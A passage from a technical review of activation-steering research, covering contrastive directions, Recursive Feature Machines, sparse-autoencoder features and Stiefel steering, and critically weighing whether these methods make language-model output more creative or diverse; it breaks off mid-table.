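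Olson and colleagues say that, on inspection, the steered stories are far more diverse than the unsteered ones, but they report no measure of diversity. The samples they print to compare layers give reason to doubt the claim. They asked for a boring story about an ordinary town and steered at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32, and all four stories are set in a Midwestern town called Oakdale. If the steering broadened the model's choices, we might expect at least one other town, although one sample per layer is weak evidence and the prompt does ask for something boring.

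As a test of a functional concept, the study shows that the push probably changes stories in ways that readers associate with creativity. It includes no comparison with a random push of the same size, and its only task is writing stories from prompts. A cleaner design would keep the story's events fixed and vary only how inventively the writer handles them.

### Creativity beside humour, quality and truthfulness

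*A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024), another early study, avoids part of this problem by starting from human judgements of answers. It tested whether methods that work for truthfulness also work for creativity, humour, quality and appropriateness. For creativity, humour and quality, it used conversations from OpenAssistant, a public collection in which volunteers had labelled the assistant's answers, and kept the answers with the most extreme labels. Each concept had 512 examples, half of them positive, and the study used three quarters of the examples for training.

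They used four models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2 and Mistral in a base version and in a version trained to follow instructions. For every layer, they recorded the activations on the first 16 tokens of each answer. They compared difference in means with two other ways of extracting a direction:

- Logistic regression trains a linear probe and uses its weights as the direction.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes differences between random pairs of examples and finds the direction along which these differences vary most.

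To steer, they added the direction to the 8, 16, 24 or 32 layers where it detected the concept most accurately. After each addition, they scaled the activation back to its original length:

*h*(steered) = ‖*h*‖ × (*h* + α*v*) / ‖*h* + α*v*‖.

In the two-dimensional example, this shrinks (2.8, 2.4) to about (0.76, 0.65), which returns the length to 1 and leaves the cosine with *v* at 0.98. The experiments covered 31 strengths for each setting, including negative ones, on 64 test prompts.

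A fair comparison between settings has to take lost fluency into account. Von Rütte and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words that actually come next in a text. They calculated the steered model's perplexity on 128 good answers from OpenAssistant. The effect of steering at strength α is then, in outline,

(*p*(α) − *p*(0)) / (PPL(α) / PPL(0)),

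where *p* is the share of answers that show the concept and PPL is the perplexity. If steering raises the share of creative answers from 0.4 to 0.6 and perplexity by a quarter, the effect is 0.2/1.25 = 0.16. If perplexity doubles, it is only 0.10.

To get one number for each setting, they fitted a smooth curve to the effects at all strengths and took the difference between its highest and lowest values, which they call the perplexity-normalised effect size (PNES). In fitting the curve, they assumed that the share of answers with the concept levels off at high steering strengths and that the logarithm of perplexity grows with α². PNES counts decreases in creativity as well as increases, so a direction that can only make answers less creative might still score well.

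The table below shows the best settings for creativity. Its last two columns give the share of answers classified as creative at the strongest negative and positive pushes that kept perplexity below 10.

| Model | Best method | Layers steered | PNES | Creative, pushed down | Creative, pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | Logistic regression | 24 | 0.23 | 24% | 53% |
| Llama-2 base | Logistic regression | 24 | 0.10 | 22% | 42% |
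| Mistral-instruct | Difference in means | 24 | 0.17 | 23% | 59% |
| Mistral base | Difference in means | 16 | 0.07 | 30% | 43% |

Steering changed the number of creative answers in every model, but the effect was modest. Averaged over all models and methods, creativity had a PNES of 0.094, the lowest of any concept, compared with 0.187 for humour, 0.245 for truthfulness and 0.273 for quality. In Llama-2-chat, steering for humour moved the share of humorous answers from 26% to 84%, a far wider range than for creativity.

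Some of that gap may come from measurement error. Mistral-7B classified the answers after seeing 16 labelled examples. Its test accuracy was 81.8% for creativity, compared with 92.4% for humour and 88.9% for quality. Classification errors pull the measured shares towards the middle. If the classifier were wrong equally often on creative and uncreative answers, a model that wrote only creative answers would score 82%, and one that wrote none would score 18%. The true range for Llama-2-chat would then be about 9% to 55%. The classifier was probably less accurate on ordinary answers, because the test set consisted of extreme examples.

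### What the creativity direction changed in the text

The classifier's instructions describe a creative answer as "funny, unexpected, inventive", so creativity overlaps with humour by definition. One positive example, a summary of *Treasure Island* mentioning only a sword fight between Kermit and Tim Curry, is also a positive example of humour. Several of the uncreative examples are about programming, while the creative ones include a haiku, a drawing of a giraffe made of keyboard characters, and an explanation of quantum tunnelling in caveman speech. If the training labels follow the same pattern, the direction may partly represent the kind of request. That could explain the kind of change steering produces, but it can't explain why there is a change, because von Rütte and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts.

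The printed samples from Llama-2-chat suggest that the direction mostly controls how playful the model sounds. With a positive push, five of the eight answers begin with "Ah", and three of those refer to an age-old question or debate when asked how to win at Minecraft, how to show someone love, and how two operating systems differ. The answer about operating systems includes a stage direction for the speaker to adjust his glasses. A negative push makes the model literal and sometimes unhelpful. Asked about the zodiac signs of Tetris pieces, it points out that Tetris pieces are not people, and it declines to speak like a teenager, saying it is an AI.

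Several of the playful answers are individually less predictable than a standard chatbot reply, but the set is repetitive because steering gave the answers to unrelated questions the same opening. Eight samples are too few to measure diversity, but they show how steering could raise a creativity score while reducing variety. Many of the unsteered English answers also contain the German word "Unterscheidung" ("distinction") mid-text, so something seems to have been wrong with the generation even before steering.

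Von Rütte and colleagues observed a similar mismatch with appropriateness, which they defined as complying with harmless requests and refusing toxic ones. Steering along that direction made the model comply more often or refuse more often, whatever the request, and did not make it better at telling the two kinds apart. They call this concept confusion, and a creativity direction that controls theatrical language would be another example.

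### Why a good detector can steer badly

Von Rütte and colleagues found that directions that detected truthfulness more accurately also steered it better, which agrees with earlier work by Li and colleagues. For the other concepts, including creativity, the relationship was weak or absent. Logistic regression was generally the most accurate detector, but difference in means steered better on average across the concepts in three of the four models. On creativity alone, each of these two methods steered best in two models, and PCA steered poorly in all four.

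They offer no definitive explanation, but the two-dimensional example suggests one. The averages were (3, 5) and (0, 1), so the texts differ by 3 in the first entry and by 4 in the second. Suppose the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4. If the entries vary independently, and equally in both sets, the best direction for telling the texts apart divides each difference by its variance, which gives more weight to the steadier entry. The result is (3/1, 4/4) = (3, 1), or (0.95, 0.32) at length 1, while the difference in means is still (0.6, 0.8). The classifier's direction separates the texts better, but a steering step of length 1 along it moves the second entry, where creative texts differ most, by only 0.32 instead of 0.8. The two directions would coincide here only if both entries varied equally.

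This can't be the full explanation, because logistic regression did better at steering for creativity in both Llama models. The result also depends on what later layers do with the added vector, which neither method takes into account.

### Recursive Feature Machines

A newer method looks for directions with a classifier that can be nonlinear. Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) in 2024 as a general learning method. In *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues adapted it to detect and steer concepts in language models.

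The method starts with activations labelled 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. It fits a predictor *f* by kernel regression, which bases the prediction for a new activation on its distance from each of the labelled ones. It then calculates the gradient of *f* at every training activation. The gradient ∇*f* is a list with one number per entry, and each number says how fast the prediction changes as that entry changes. The method multiplies each gradient by itself to form a square matrix and averages the results:

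*M* = (1/*n*) Σ ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ) ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)ᵀ.

The top eigenvector of *M* is the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive on average. If the gradient is (2, 0) at one activation and (0, 1) at another, *M* has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the top eigenvector is (1, 0). The next round refits the predictor, using *M* to redefine distance so that differences along sensitive directions count for more. After several rounds, the top eigenvector of the final *M* becomes the steering vector. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so Davarmanesh and colleagues choose it by checking whether the direction correlates positively or negatively with the labels. Steering then adds the vector to the activations as usual, with a separate vector for each layer.

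Beaglehole and colleagues used as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept and steered models towards particular human languages, programming languages, and poetic or Shakespearean English. Poetic English is the closest of these to creativity, but it is a style, and a model can use it to write unoriginal verse.

Davarmanesh and colleagues tested RFM against older methods on a benchmark of 512 concepts that Beaglehole and colleagues developed. The concepts fall into five classes: fears, fields of expertise, personas, moods, and places that someone might love. None of the classes is creativity, though moods and personas come closest, with examples such as "sarcastically playful" and Albert Einstein. The benchmark checks whether GPT-4o recognises the concept in answers to five short questions, not whether the answers are original, useful or varied, so even a mood such as inspiration would be a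 poor substitute for creativity. It also takes the best result over several steering strengths for each question, which makes every method look more reliable than it would be at one fixed strength.

The benchmark shows how sensitive all these methods are to the choice of token. Every prompt ended with the same four formatting tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn, and Davarmanesh and colleagues extracted directions from each of them separately. They also tried choosing a token for each layer. Each concept prompt began with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and they picked whichever of the four tokens drew most heavily on that instruction through the model's attention mechanism. The table gives the average success rate over the five classes in Llama-3.1-8B.

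| Method | Worst fixed token | Best fixed token | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 26.6% | 61.3% | 78.2% |
| Difference in means | 24.3% | 49.4% | 74.4% |
| PCA | 24.2% | 49.1% | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 26.8% | 55.1% | 69.7% |
| Linear regression | 27.3% | 40.2% | 50.8% |

Difference in means comes within four points of RFM with a well-chosen token, but its success rate falls by 50 points with a badly chosen one. The best token depends on the concept. For fears, RFM succeeded 74.5% of the time with one token and 10.3% with another. For moods, the second token was better, succeeding 99.0% of the time compared with 72.5% for the first.

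RFM gains a larger advantage from graded labels, which difference in means can't use in its standard form. An instruction to personify someone afraid of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", yet the usual labels treat both as full examples of the concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the label 1 with the token's attention to the instruction, which raised RFM's success rate from 78.2% to 94.8%. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, graded labels did worse than ordinary ones (72.5% against 83.0%) until the researchers tripled the data.

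These results make the weak effects from 2024 harder to interpret. Von Rütte and colleagues took their activations from the first 16 tokens of the answer for every concept, and creativity may show up more clearly elsewhere. Their low score for creativity therefore applies only to that way of extracting the direction, and a better one might steer considerably more. However, the 512 directions all come from comparing prompts with and without an instruction. For creativity, this method would find a direction for being told to be creative, so the objection that Schapiro and colleagues raised would apply again.

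### Predicting whether a direction will steer

Trying every token, layer and strength takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance whether a set of activations will give a usable direction. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (September 2026), Bhattarai and Alhanai looked for statistics that predict this for CAA. They tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They built a direction from half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. They defined steerability as the slope of the line relating steering strength to the model's preference for the desired answer over the undesired one.

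The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio. If μ is the difference in means before normalising,

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative activations),

where the total variance of a set is the sum of the variances of all the entries. In the two-dimensional example, ‖μ‖² is 25. If every entry has variance 1 in both sets, the denominator is 4 and the ratio is 6.25. If every entry has variance 25, the ratio is 0.25. The direction is (0.6, 0.8) in both cases, but in the second case the two sets overlap heavily.

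Across all models, datasets and layers, the ratio correlated with steerability at *r* = 0.76, so it accounts for somewhat more than half of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for differences between datasets, and also after they controlled for differences between layers. A second statistic, the average cosine similarity between μ and the difference within each pair of texts, correlated with steerability nearly as strongly. It is high when every pair differs in much the same way.

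To find out why these statistics work, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations that contained one known concept direction and many unrelated ones as noise. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly with how well the difference in means recovered the known direction (rank correlation 0.91). It correlated only weakly with the number of noise directions active at once (−0.33) and not at all with how much the directions overlapped. This suggests that steering fails mainly when the subtraction yields the wrong direction, although they stress that their results from real models are correlations and that some other factor may explain them.

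It isn't clear how far this applies to creativity. The study measured preferences between two given answers and never had a model write freely, so it could not detect a loss of fluency. None of its datasets concerns creativity, and open-ended tasks usually have no single desired answer whose probability could be measured.

Both statistics would nevertheless be easy to calculate for the 500 pairs of story prompts that Olson and colleagues used. If a crash, a dying narrator and a hostile crowd shift the activations in unrelated ways, the pairs will agree poorly with their average, and steering will probably be weak. If the pairs agree well, the direction should steer reliably, but perhaps because they all contrast an eventful story with an uneventful one. A high ratio suggests that the pairs isolate some consistent difference, but researchers would have to test whether that difference is creativity.

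## Searching for creativity features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns thousands of directions, called features, from a model's activations on ordinary text. Researchers work out afterwards what each feature represents. An SAE might therefore reveal a creativity direction that no one had thought to look for, whereas difference in means can only find what separates the texts that researchers choose to contrast.

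No study appears to have identified an SAE feature for creativity, steered it and measured whether the output became more creative. The closest work concerns features for storytelling, surprise in conversation, and the words a model uses especially often.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into a much longer list *z*, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild *x* from *z*:

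*z* = σ(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

Each entry of *z* measures how active one feature is, and the function σ sets most entries to zero. Column *i* of *W*_dec is the direction *d*ᵢ for feature *i*, so the rebuilt activation is a fixed offset plus the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's activity.

Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give it in this form for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models:

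loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second adds a penalty of λ for each active feature. Other SAEs instead penalise the features' total activity or keep only the *K* most active features for each token.

For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the SAE has three feature directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly with activities of 3 and 4 on the first two features, for a penalty of 2λ, or with an activity of 5 on the third feature alone, for a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours features that can each capture a frequent pattern alone. Researchers hope that these patterns match concepts, because any one passage involves only a few of the concepts that a model can represent.

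The loss doesn't reward features for matching human concepts, though, and Jørgensen and Hansen note that the learned features may not be a complete list. An SAE can also divide one concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. Creativity seems especially likely to be split or missing, because it depends on a whole passage and an SAE processes one token's activation at a time.

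### Labelling and steering a feature

To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. The public website Neuronpedia publishes such labels. Researchers looking for a particular behaviour can search the labels, or rank features by how much more active they are on texts that show the behaviour than on other texts.

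The simplest way to steer with a feature is to add its direction to the residual stream, just as with any other steering vector. Another way is to clamp the feature, which means fixing its activity at a chosen value α. Because the SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, Jørgensen and Hansen add the original error back after clamping. The terms that don't involve the clamped feature *f* then cancel, leaving

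*x*(steered) = *x* + (α − *z*_f) *d*_f.

Clamping is therefore the same as adding the direction, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already was.

### Input features and output features

A feature's label describes the text on which the feature is active, not how the feature affects the text that follows. A feature that is active on poems may help the model detect verse without making inventive next words more likely.

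In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score features to separate input features, which mainly capture patterns in what the model reads, from output features, which mainly affect what it writes. They apply the model's final conversion into token probabilities to a feature's direction and list the 20 highest-ranked tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list.

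For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strengthen the feature heavily. They then take the highest-ranked token from the feature's list and compute

*P* = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability.

The output score is *P* with steering minus *P* without it. Because the vocabulary is very large, the bracket is close to 1 for any highly ranked token, so the score is roughly the increase in that token's probability.

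One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model activates on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is practically zero. Moderate steering did nothing useful, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

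Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, output scores were high in the last third, and few features scored high on both. Features with high output scores steered better. Without selection, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. When the researchers kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. Keeping random subsets of the same size made no significant difference.

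This result follows partly from the method, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. It is also hard to apply to creativity, which has no list of typical words. A feature that made a model's word choices less predictable might not promote any particular token, and selecting features by output score would then exclude it. The middle layers, where both scores were low, may be a better place to look for such an abstract feature.

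### Comparisons with simpler methods

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with other methods on 500 concepts, using the same two Gemma models and two layers of each. The steered models answered ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

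Prompting scored highest, with an average of 0.894. Difference in means scored 0.239 and SAE features 0.165, even though the concepts came from the SAE features' own labels.

The benchmark also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples instead of their published labels raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes were among the best detectors, at 0.940, but scored only 0.098 on steering, lower than SAE features chosen either way. These results match what von Rütte and colleagues found for creativity: better detection does not reliably bring better steering.

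Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to the labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on the larger model with their output score as a filter:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
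| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but some of it appeared before they filtered any features. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain that part. The filter raised their own unfiltered scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Because the benchmark pairs each concept with one feature, filtering out a feature also removes its concept. The filtered average therefore measures how well SAEs steer when a good output feature exists, which is little help to someone who wants to steer creativity and has no such feature for it.

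Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They used Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags by comparing how often each feature was active in posts with and without the tag, then dropped features with very low output scores. The selected features came close to LoRA's performance on the benchmark but did worse than prompting. Applying this method to creativity would require many texts that people had labelled as creative or not, and those labels would introduce the same confounds that affect probes and contrasting texts.

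Using several features at once may help too. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. Features whose directions resemble that of a linear probe tend to steer about equally well, so steering a concept that has split into several features may require using all of them.

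Later work has narrowed the gap between SAEs and other ways of changing a model's activations, but prompting still ranks above SAE steering. That ranking may not hold for diversity. The benchmark rewards a model for mentioning a concept, which is easy to request in a prompt, but prompts that ask for variety have had limited success.

### Features for storytelling

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, looked for features that a model uses when it writes fiction. They had trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 public-domain books to expand a request into a plan and then into a novel. Their SAE has 82,944 features, of which at most 64 are active for any token. They call the analysis exploratory, and it has five stages:

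1. A language model read 3,600 generated samples, including their prompts, and proposed short labels for patterns in them. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 1,632 labels.
2. For each label, a language model marked the words in the samples that expressed it. The researchers looked for features that were active on or near those words.
3. A language model renamed each candidate feature after reading the passages that activated it.
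4. The researchers tested whether the feature affected the model's choice between two possible next words, such as "conflict" and "peace".
5. They checked the feature's activity token by token in the surrounding text, and rejected candidates that mostly responded to formatting or other irrelevant patterns.

Two different kinds of evidence enter this process. In the second stage, the researchers estimated each feature's influence by attribution. If *J* is the score that the model gives to the matching word minus the score for the alternative, then

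influence of feature *i* ≈ *z*ᵢ × ∂*J*/∂*z*ᵢ.

This multiplies the feature's activity by the rate at which *J* changes with it. The approximation takes little compute, and Zierstek and colleagues used it only to rank candidates. In the fourth stage, they added the feature's direction to the activation and measured the actual change in *J*.

They kept six writing mechanisms. The support score in the table is the average fall in *J* when the feature is removed, so a positive score means the feature favours the matching word.

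| Mechanism | Passages tested | Mean support | Passages in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 24 | +0.847 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | 24 | +0.527 | 83% |
| Investigating a hidden truth | 32 | +0.142 | 62% |
| Secret or uncanny discovery | 32 | +0.018 | 44% |
| Explaining how a plot develops (several features) | 216 | +0.016 | 53% |
| Survival at a cost | 64 | +0.138 | 61% |

Since *J* is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, a support of 0.847 means the feature typically multiplies the odds of the matching word by about 2.3. For the choice between "conflict" and "peace", the support was 1.42, or a factor of about 4. A support of 0.016 changes the odds by less than 2%.

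Only the conflict and threat features have strong support. If a feature had no consistent effect, about half the passages would support it by chance, and the features for uncanny discovery and plot development are close to that. The uncanny feature favoured "secret" over "ordinary" (+0.46) but, contrary to its name, "romance" over "conspiracy" (−0.74). Zierstek and colleagues acknowledge that its effects are mixed and that the plot-development group doesn't behave like a single concept. The percentages may also be too high, since the passages come from candidates that had already passed the intervention test. The study reports no comparison with randomly chosen features.

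Zierstek and colleagues used these features to change one next-word choice at a time, not to steer whole stories, so their results don't show whether steering would make stories more original, better or more varied. The two strongest features also seem to represent eventfulness more than creativity, like the direction Olson and colleagues found. Strengthening the conflict feature might well produce more exciting openings, but if it did so for every prompt, the stories could become more alike.

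### A feature for surprise in conversation

Steering provides better evidence for a feature that may affect how varied a model's reasoning is. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, do well partly because the chain resembles a conversation between different points of view. They tested this with a 32,768-feature SAE at layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

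The researchers collected about 50 passages that activated each feature and had a language model judge which ones came from conversations. They kept features that were usually active within the first four tokens of a sentence and for which more than half the passages were judged conversational. From these they picked feature 30939, which a language model described as marking "surprise, realization, or acknowledgment", because earlier work links expressions of surprise to changes of perspective. The feature is active on words such as "Oh!" and on only 0.016% of tokens overall, and 65.7% of its passages were judged conversational.

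The researchers steered the model on 1,024 problems from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, the player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Adding the feature at strength 10 raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Accuracy was lower at strengths of 15 and −15, and the researchers left these settings out of the main analysis.

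To see whether steering with any feature would have helped, they also tested 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones. They tested each on 16 problems, with the strength set at twice the feature's highest recorded activity. Feature 30939 improved accuracy much more than either group did on average. The random conversational features did about 4 percentage points better than the non-conversational ones. This is a stronger control than most studies of creativity directions have, and it makes it unlikely that the improvement came simply from disturbing the model. The result also fits the distinction between input and output features, since many features are active in conversation but strengthening a typical one does little.

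With steering, the model's reasoning also contained about one more change of perspective and one more conflict between perspectives per problem, as judged by a language model and after adjusting for length. To look for variety in the reasoning model's internal features, Kim and colleagues had a language model classify them. It labeled 5,455 features as related to personality, such as expressions of frustration, and 15,436 as related to expertise, such as financial terms. With steering, about 316 more personality features and 391 more expertise features became active at some point in the reasoning, again after adjusting for length. Activity was also spread more evenly across the features.

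The researchers measured features at layer 15, the same layer where they added the steering vector. If they recorded the activations with the vector still in place, it may have activated some of the extra features directly, without any change in the ideas. The expertise category also includes almost half of all the features, so it is a very loose measure of how many fields of knowledge the model draws on.

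The gain in accuracy might come from more checking instead of more varied perspectives. Steering added 5.8 instances of verification per problem, far more than any other behaviour Kim and colleagues counted. Using a statistical model, they estimated that steering had a direct effect of 0.228 on accuracy and a smaller indirect effect of 0.066 through verification and three other reasoning strategies. These estimates depend on the statistical model including every important influence, and the direct effect could have many causes besides more varied perspectives.

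Even if the feature does broaden the reasoning, it does so within one chain of thought. Countdown rewards any correct equation, so it mainly tests convergent thinking. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether repeated answers to an open-ended question differed more from one another, which is the kind of variety that mode collapse reduces. Feature 30939 is therefore a good candidate for such an experiment, but it is not yet an established diversity feature.

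### Suppressing a favourite vocabulary

Researchers could also try to increase diversity by weakening the features that promote a model's most common answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, asked three small models questions such as "what fascinates you?" many times. Qwen3-1.7B used at least one of eight nouns about the mind or philosophy in 81.7% of its answers. The other two models each had their own set of frequent words. In each model, suppressing one SAE feature reduced the use of that model's frequent words to 9–40% of the original rate.

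Reducing a model's use of its favourite words doesn't necessarily produce more ideas, because the model may just switch to another favourite. Something similar happened with a Qwen feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", for statements in which a model points out that it is an AI. These statements appeared in 87.5% of the model's unsteered answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the feature a lot eliminated them, although the label suggests that they should have become more common. At a moderate strength, the model instead wrote like a contemplative philosopher, and only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. In Gemma, weakening a similar feature replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we". A feature's label may therefore describe its ordinary activity accurately but be misleading at the strengths researchers use for steering.

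Features can also interact. Suppressing any one of three nearly unrelated Qwen features left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three together produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that disturbed the activations by the same amount produced it in 6 of 2,400. The damage therefore depended on the choice of directions as well as the size of the change.

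The random directions, however, reduced the variety of words within the text by about a third. A creativity feature could therefore look better than a random direction applied at the same strength only because it damages the text less, so a fair experiment also needs a comparison with the unsteered model.

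## Pushing parallel answers apart without naming a concept

Adding one fixed direction is a limited way to increase diversity, because diversity depends on the differences between answers and a fixed direction shifts every answer the same way. Suppose a model answers a prompt twice, with activations (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.63 apart. Adding (0, 0.6) to both gives (1, 0.6) and (0.8, 1.2), which are still 0.63 apart. Adding (0, −0.6) to the first and (0, 0.6) to the second gives (1, −0.6) and (0.8, 1.2), which are 1.81 apart.

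A shared push can still change the variety of the text. Later layers are nonlinear, so two activations that stay equally far apart may produce words that are more or less alike than before. In the example, the shared push also raises the cosine similarity from 0.80 to 0.90. Most transformers rescale activations before each layer, so the angle between activations affects the output as well as the distance. A CAA direction may therefore reduce mode collapse or make it worse, but the method for building it doesn't optimize for either.

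The more direct approach gives each answer its own push, without needing examples of creative text or even a concept to steer towards.

### Stiefel activation steering

In *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) introduce a method called STARS, which generates *N* answers to a prompt in parallel. At every token, it does the following:

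1. It collects one activation from each run at a chosen layer. These are the outputs of the attention heads, before the model adds them to the residual stream.
2. It calculates *N* pushes, one for each run, that make the activations span a large volume.
3. It adds each push to its own run, and the later layers use the changed activations to predict the next token.

Two activations span a parallelogram, three span a slanted box, and larger numbers span the equivalent shape in more dimensions. The volume is zero if two activations point the same way. If the columns of *H* are the activations and the columns of *V* are the pushes, the squared volume is the determinant of (*H* + *V*)ᵀ(*H* + *V*). STARS therefore looks for the *V* that minimises

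−log det[(*H* + *V*)ᵀ(*H* + *V*)], subject to *V*ᵀ*V* = α*I*.

The constraint fixes the length of every push at √α, so the pushes can't grow without limit, and keeps them at right angles to each other, so each run gets a different one. The set of all *V* that satisfy the constraint is called a Stiefel manifold, which gives the method its name.

The two activations in the example span an area of 0.6. Adding (0.6, 0) to the first and (0, 0.6) to the second satisfies the constraint and raises the area to 1.92, but it raises the distance between them only to 1.44. The earlier pushes in opposite directions gave a larger distance (1.81) and a smaller area (1.68). Volume, which is area in two dimensions, therefore measures difference imperfectly, because it also grows when the activations get longer.

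Solving the problem properly at every token would take too long. Zhu and colleagues instead start from random pushes at right angles to each other and to all the current activations. They take a single step that tilts the pushes towards the activations, then restore the lengths and right angles. The size of the step is

η = Σ *s*ᵢ / (2 Σ *s*ᵢ²), with *s*ᵢ = σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + α),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of *H*, which measure how far the activations extend along each of their main axes. In numerical tests, this step came within about 2% of the slow method's result and took about 3% of the time. The random starting pushes were already within 7%, so most of the volume comes from pushing the runs in random perpendicular directions.

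The pushes are also very large. Zhu and colleagues set α to *C*‖*H*‖², where ‖*H*‖ is the largest singular value and *C* is usually 0.1 or 0.5. When *N* runs have nearly identical activations, ‖*H*‖² is about *N* times the squared length of one activation. With 20 runs and *C* = 0.5, each push is about √10, or 3.2, times as long as the activation it changes. The model can probably tolerate this because the residual stream still carries the results of earlier layers. When Zhu and colleagues instead applied the method to the residual stream of a small Gemma model with *C* = 0.5, only 25% to 29% of the programs the model wrote had valid syntax, and almost none were useful.

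### More varied tests and less original ideas

In the first benchmark, TestEval, a model writes 20 tests for a program. The benchmark measures coverage, the share of the program's lines that at least one test runs. Zhu and colleagues compared STARS with ordinary sampling, with random pushes, and with pushing each run away from the average of all the runs. The table shows percentages at a temperature of 1.0, with a strength of 0.5 for each kind of push.

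| Method | Gemma 2B: valid syntax | Gemma 2B: lines covered | Qwen3 1.7B: valid syntax | Qwen3 1.7B: lines covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 89.9 | 5.4 | 18.1 | 60.0 |
| Random pushes | 90.0 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 71.7 |
| Pushes away from the average | 90.8 | 4.5 | 83.1 | 74.3 |
| STARS | 79.8 | 34.8 | 72.2 | 91.1 |

STARS did far better than random pushes on Gemma. Its advantage was smaller on Qwen, where at a temperature of 0.2 random pushes raised coverage from 4.7% to 58.4% and STARS raised it to 91.4%. Zhu and colleagues don't state how large the random pushes were, so it is unclear whether they were the same size as those of STARS.

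STARS achieved most of its gain with a single test per program, raising coverage from 5.3% to 33.8% on Gemma and from 57.2% to 82.2% on Qwen. Combining that test with the other 19 added 8.9 points on Qwen with steering and 2.8 points without it, so steering did make the set more usefully varied, but by much less than the overall figures suggest. Much of the improvement came from more tests running without errors. Their share rose from 1.0% to 3.8% on Gemma and from 11.9% to 41.9% on Qwen. Variety may have contributed indirectly, since 20 different tests are more likely than 20 near copies to include one that runs.

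The second benchmark, LiveIdeaBench, is closer to creativity. The model proposes four scientific ideas for each of 118 keywords, and GPT-4.1-mini scores them from 0 to 10. The score called fluency is in practice a measure of diversity, because the judge decides how similar the four ideas are. Zhu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B with three random seeds and report these averages, among others:

| Temperature | Method | Originality | Feasibility | Clarity | Fluency (diversity) |
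|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Ordinary sampling | 6.01 | 5.90 | 6.15 | 5.27 |
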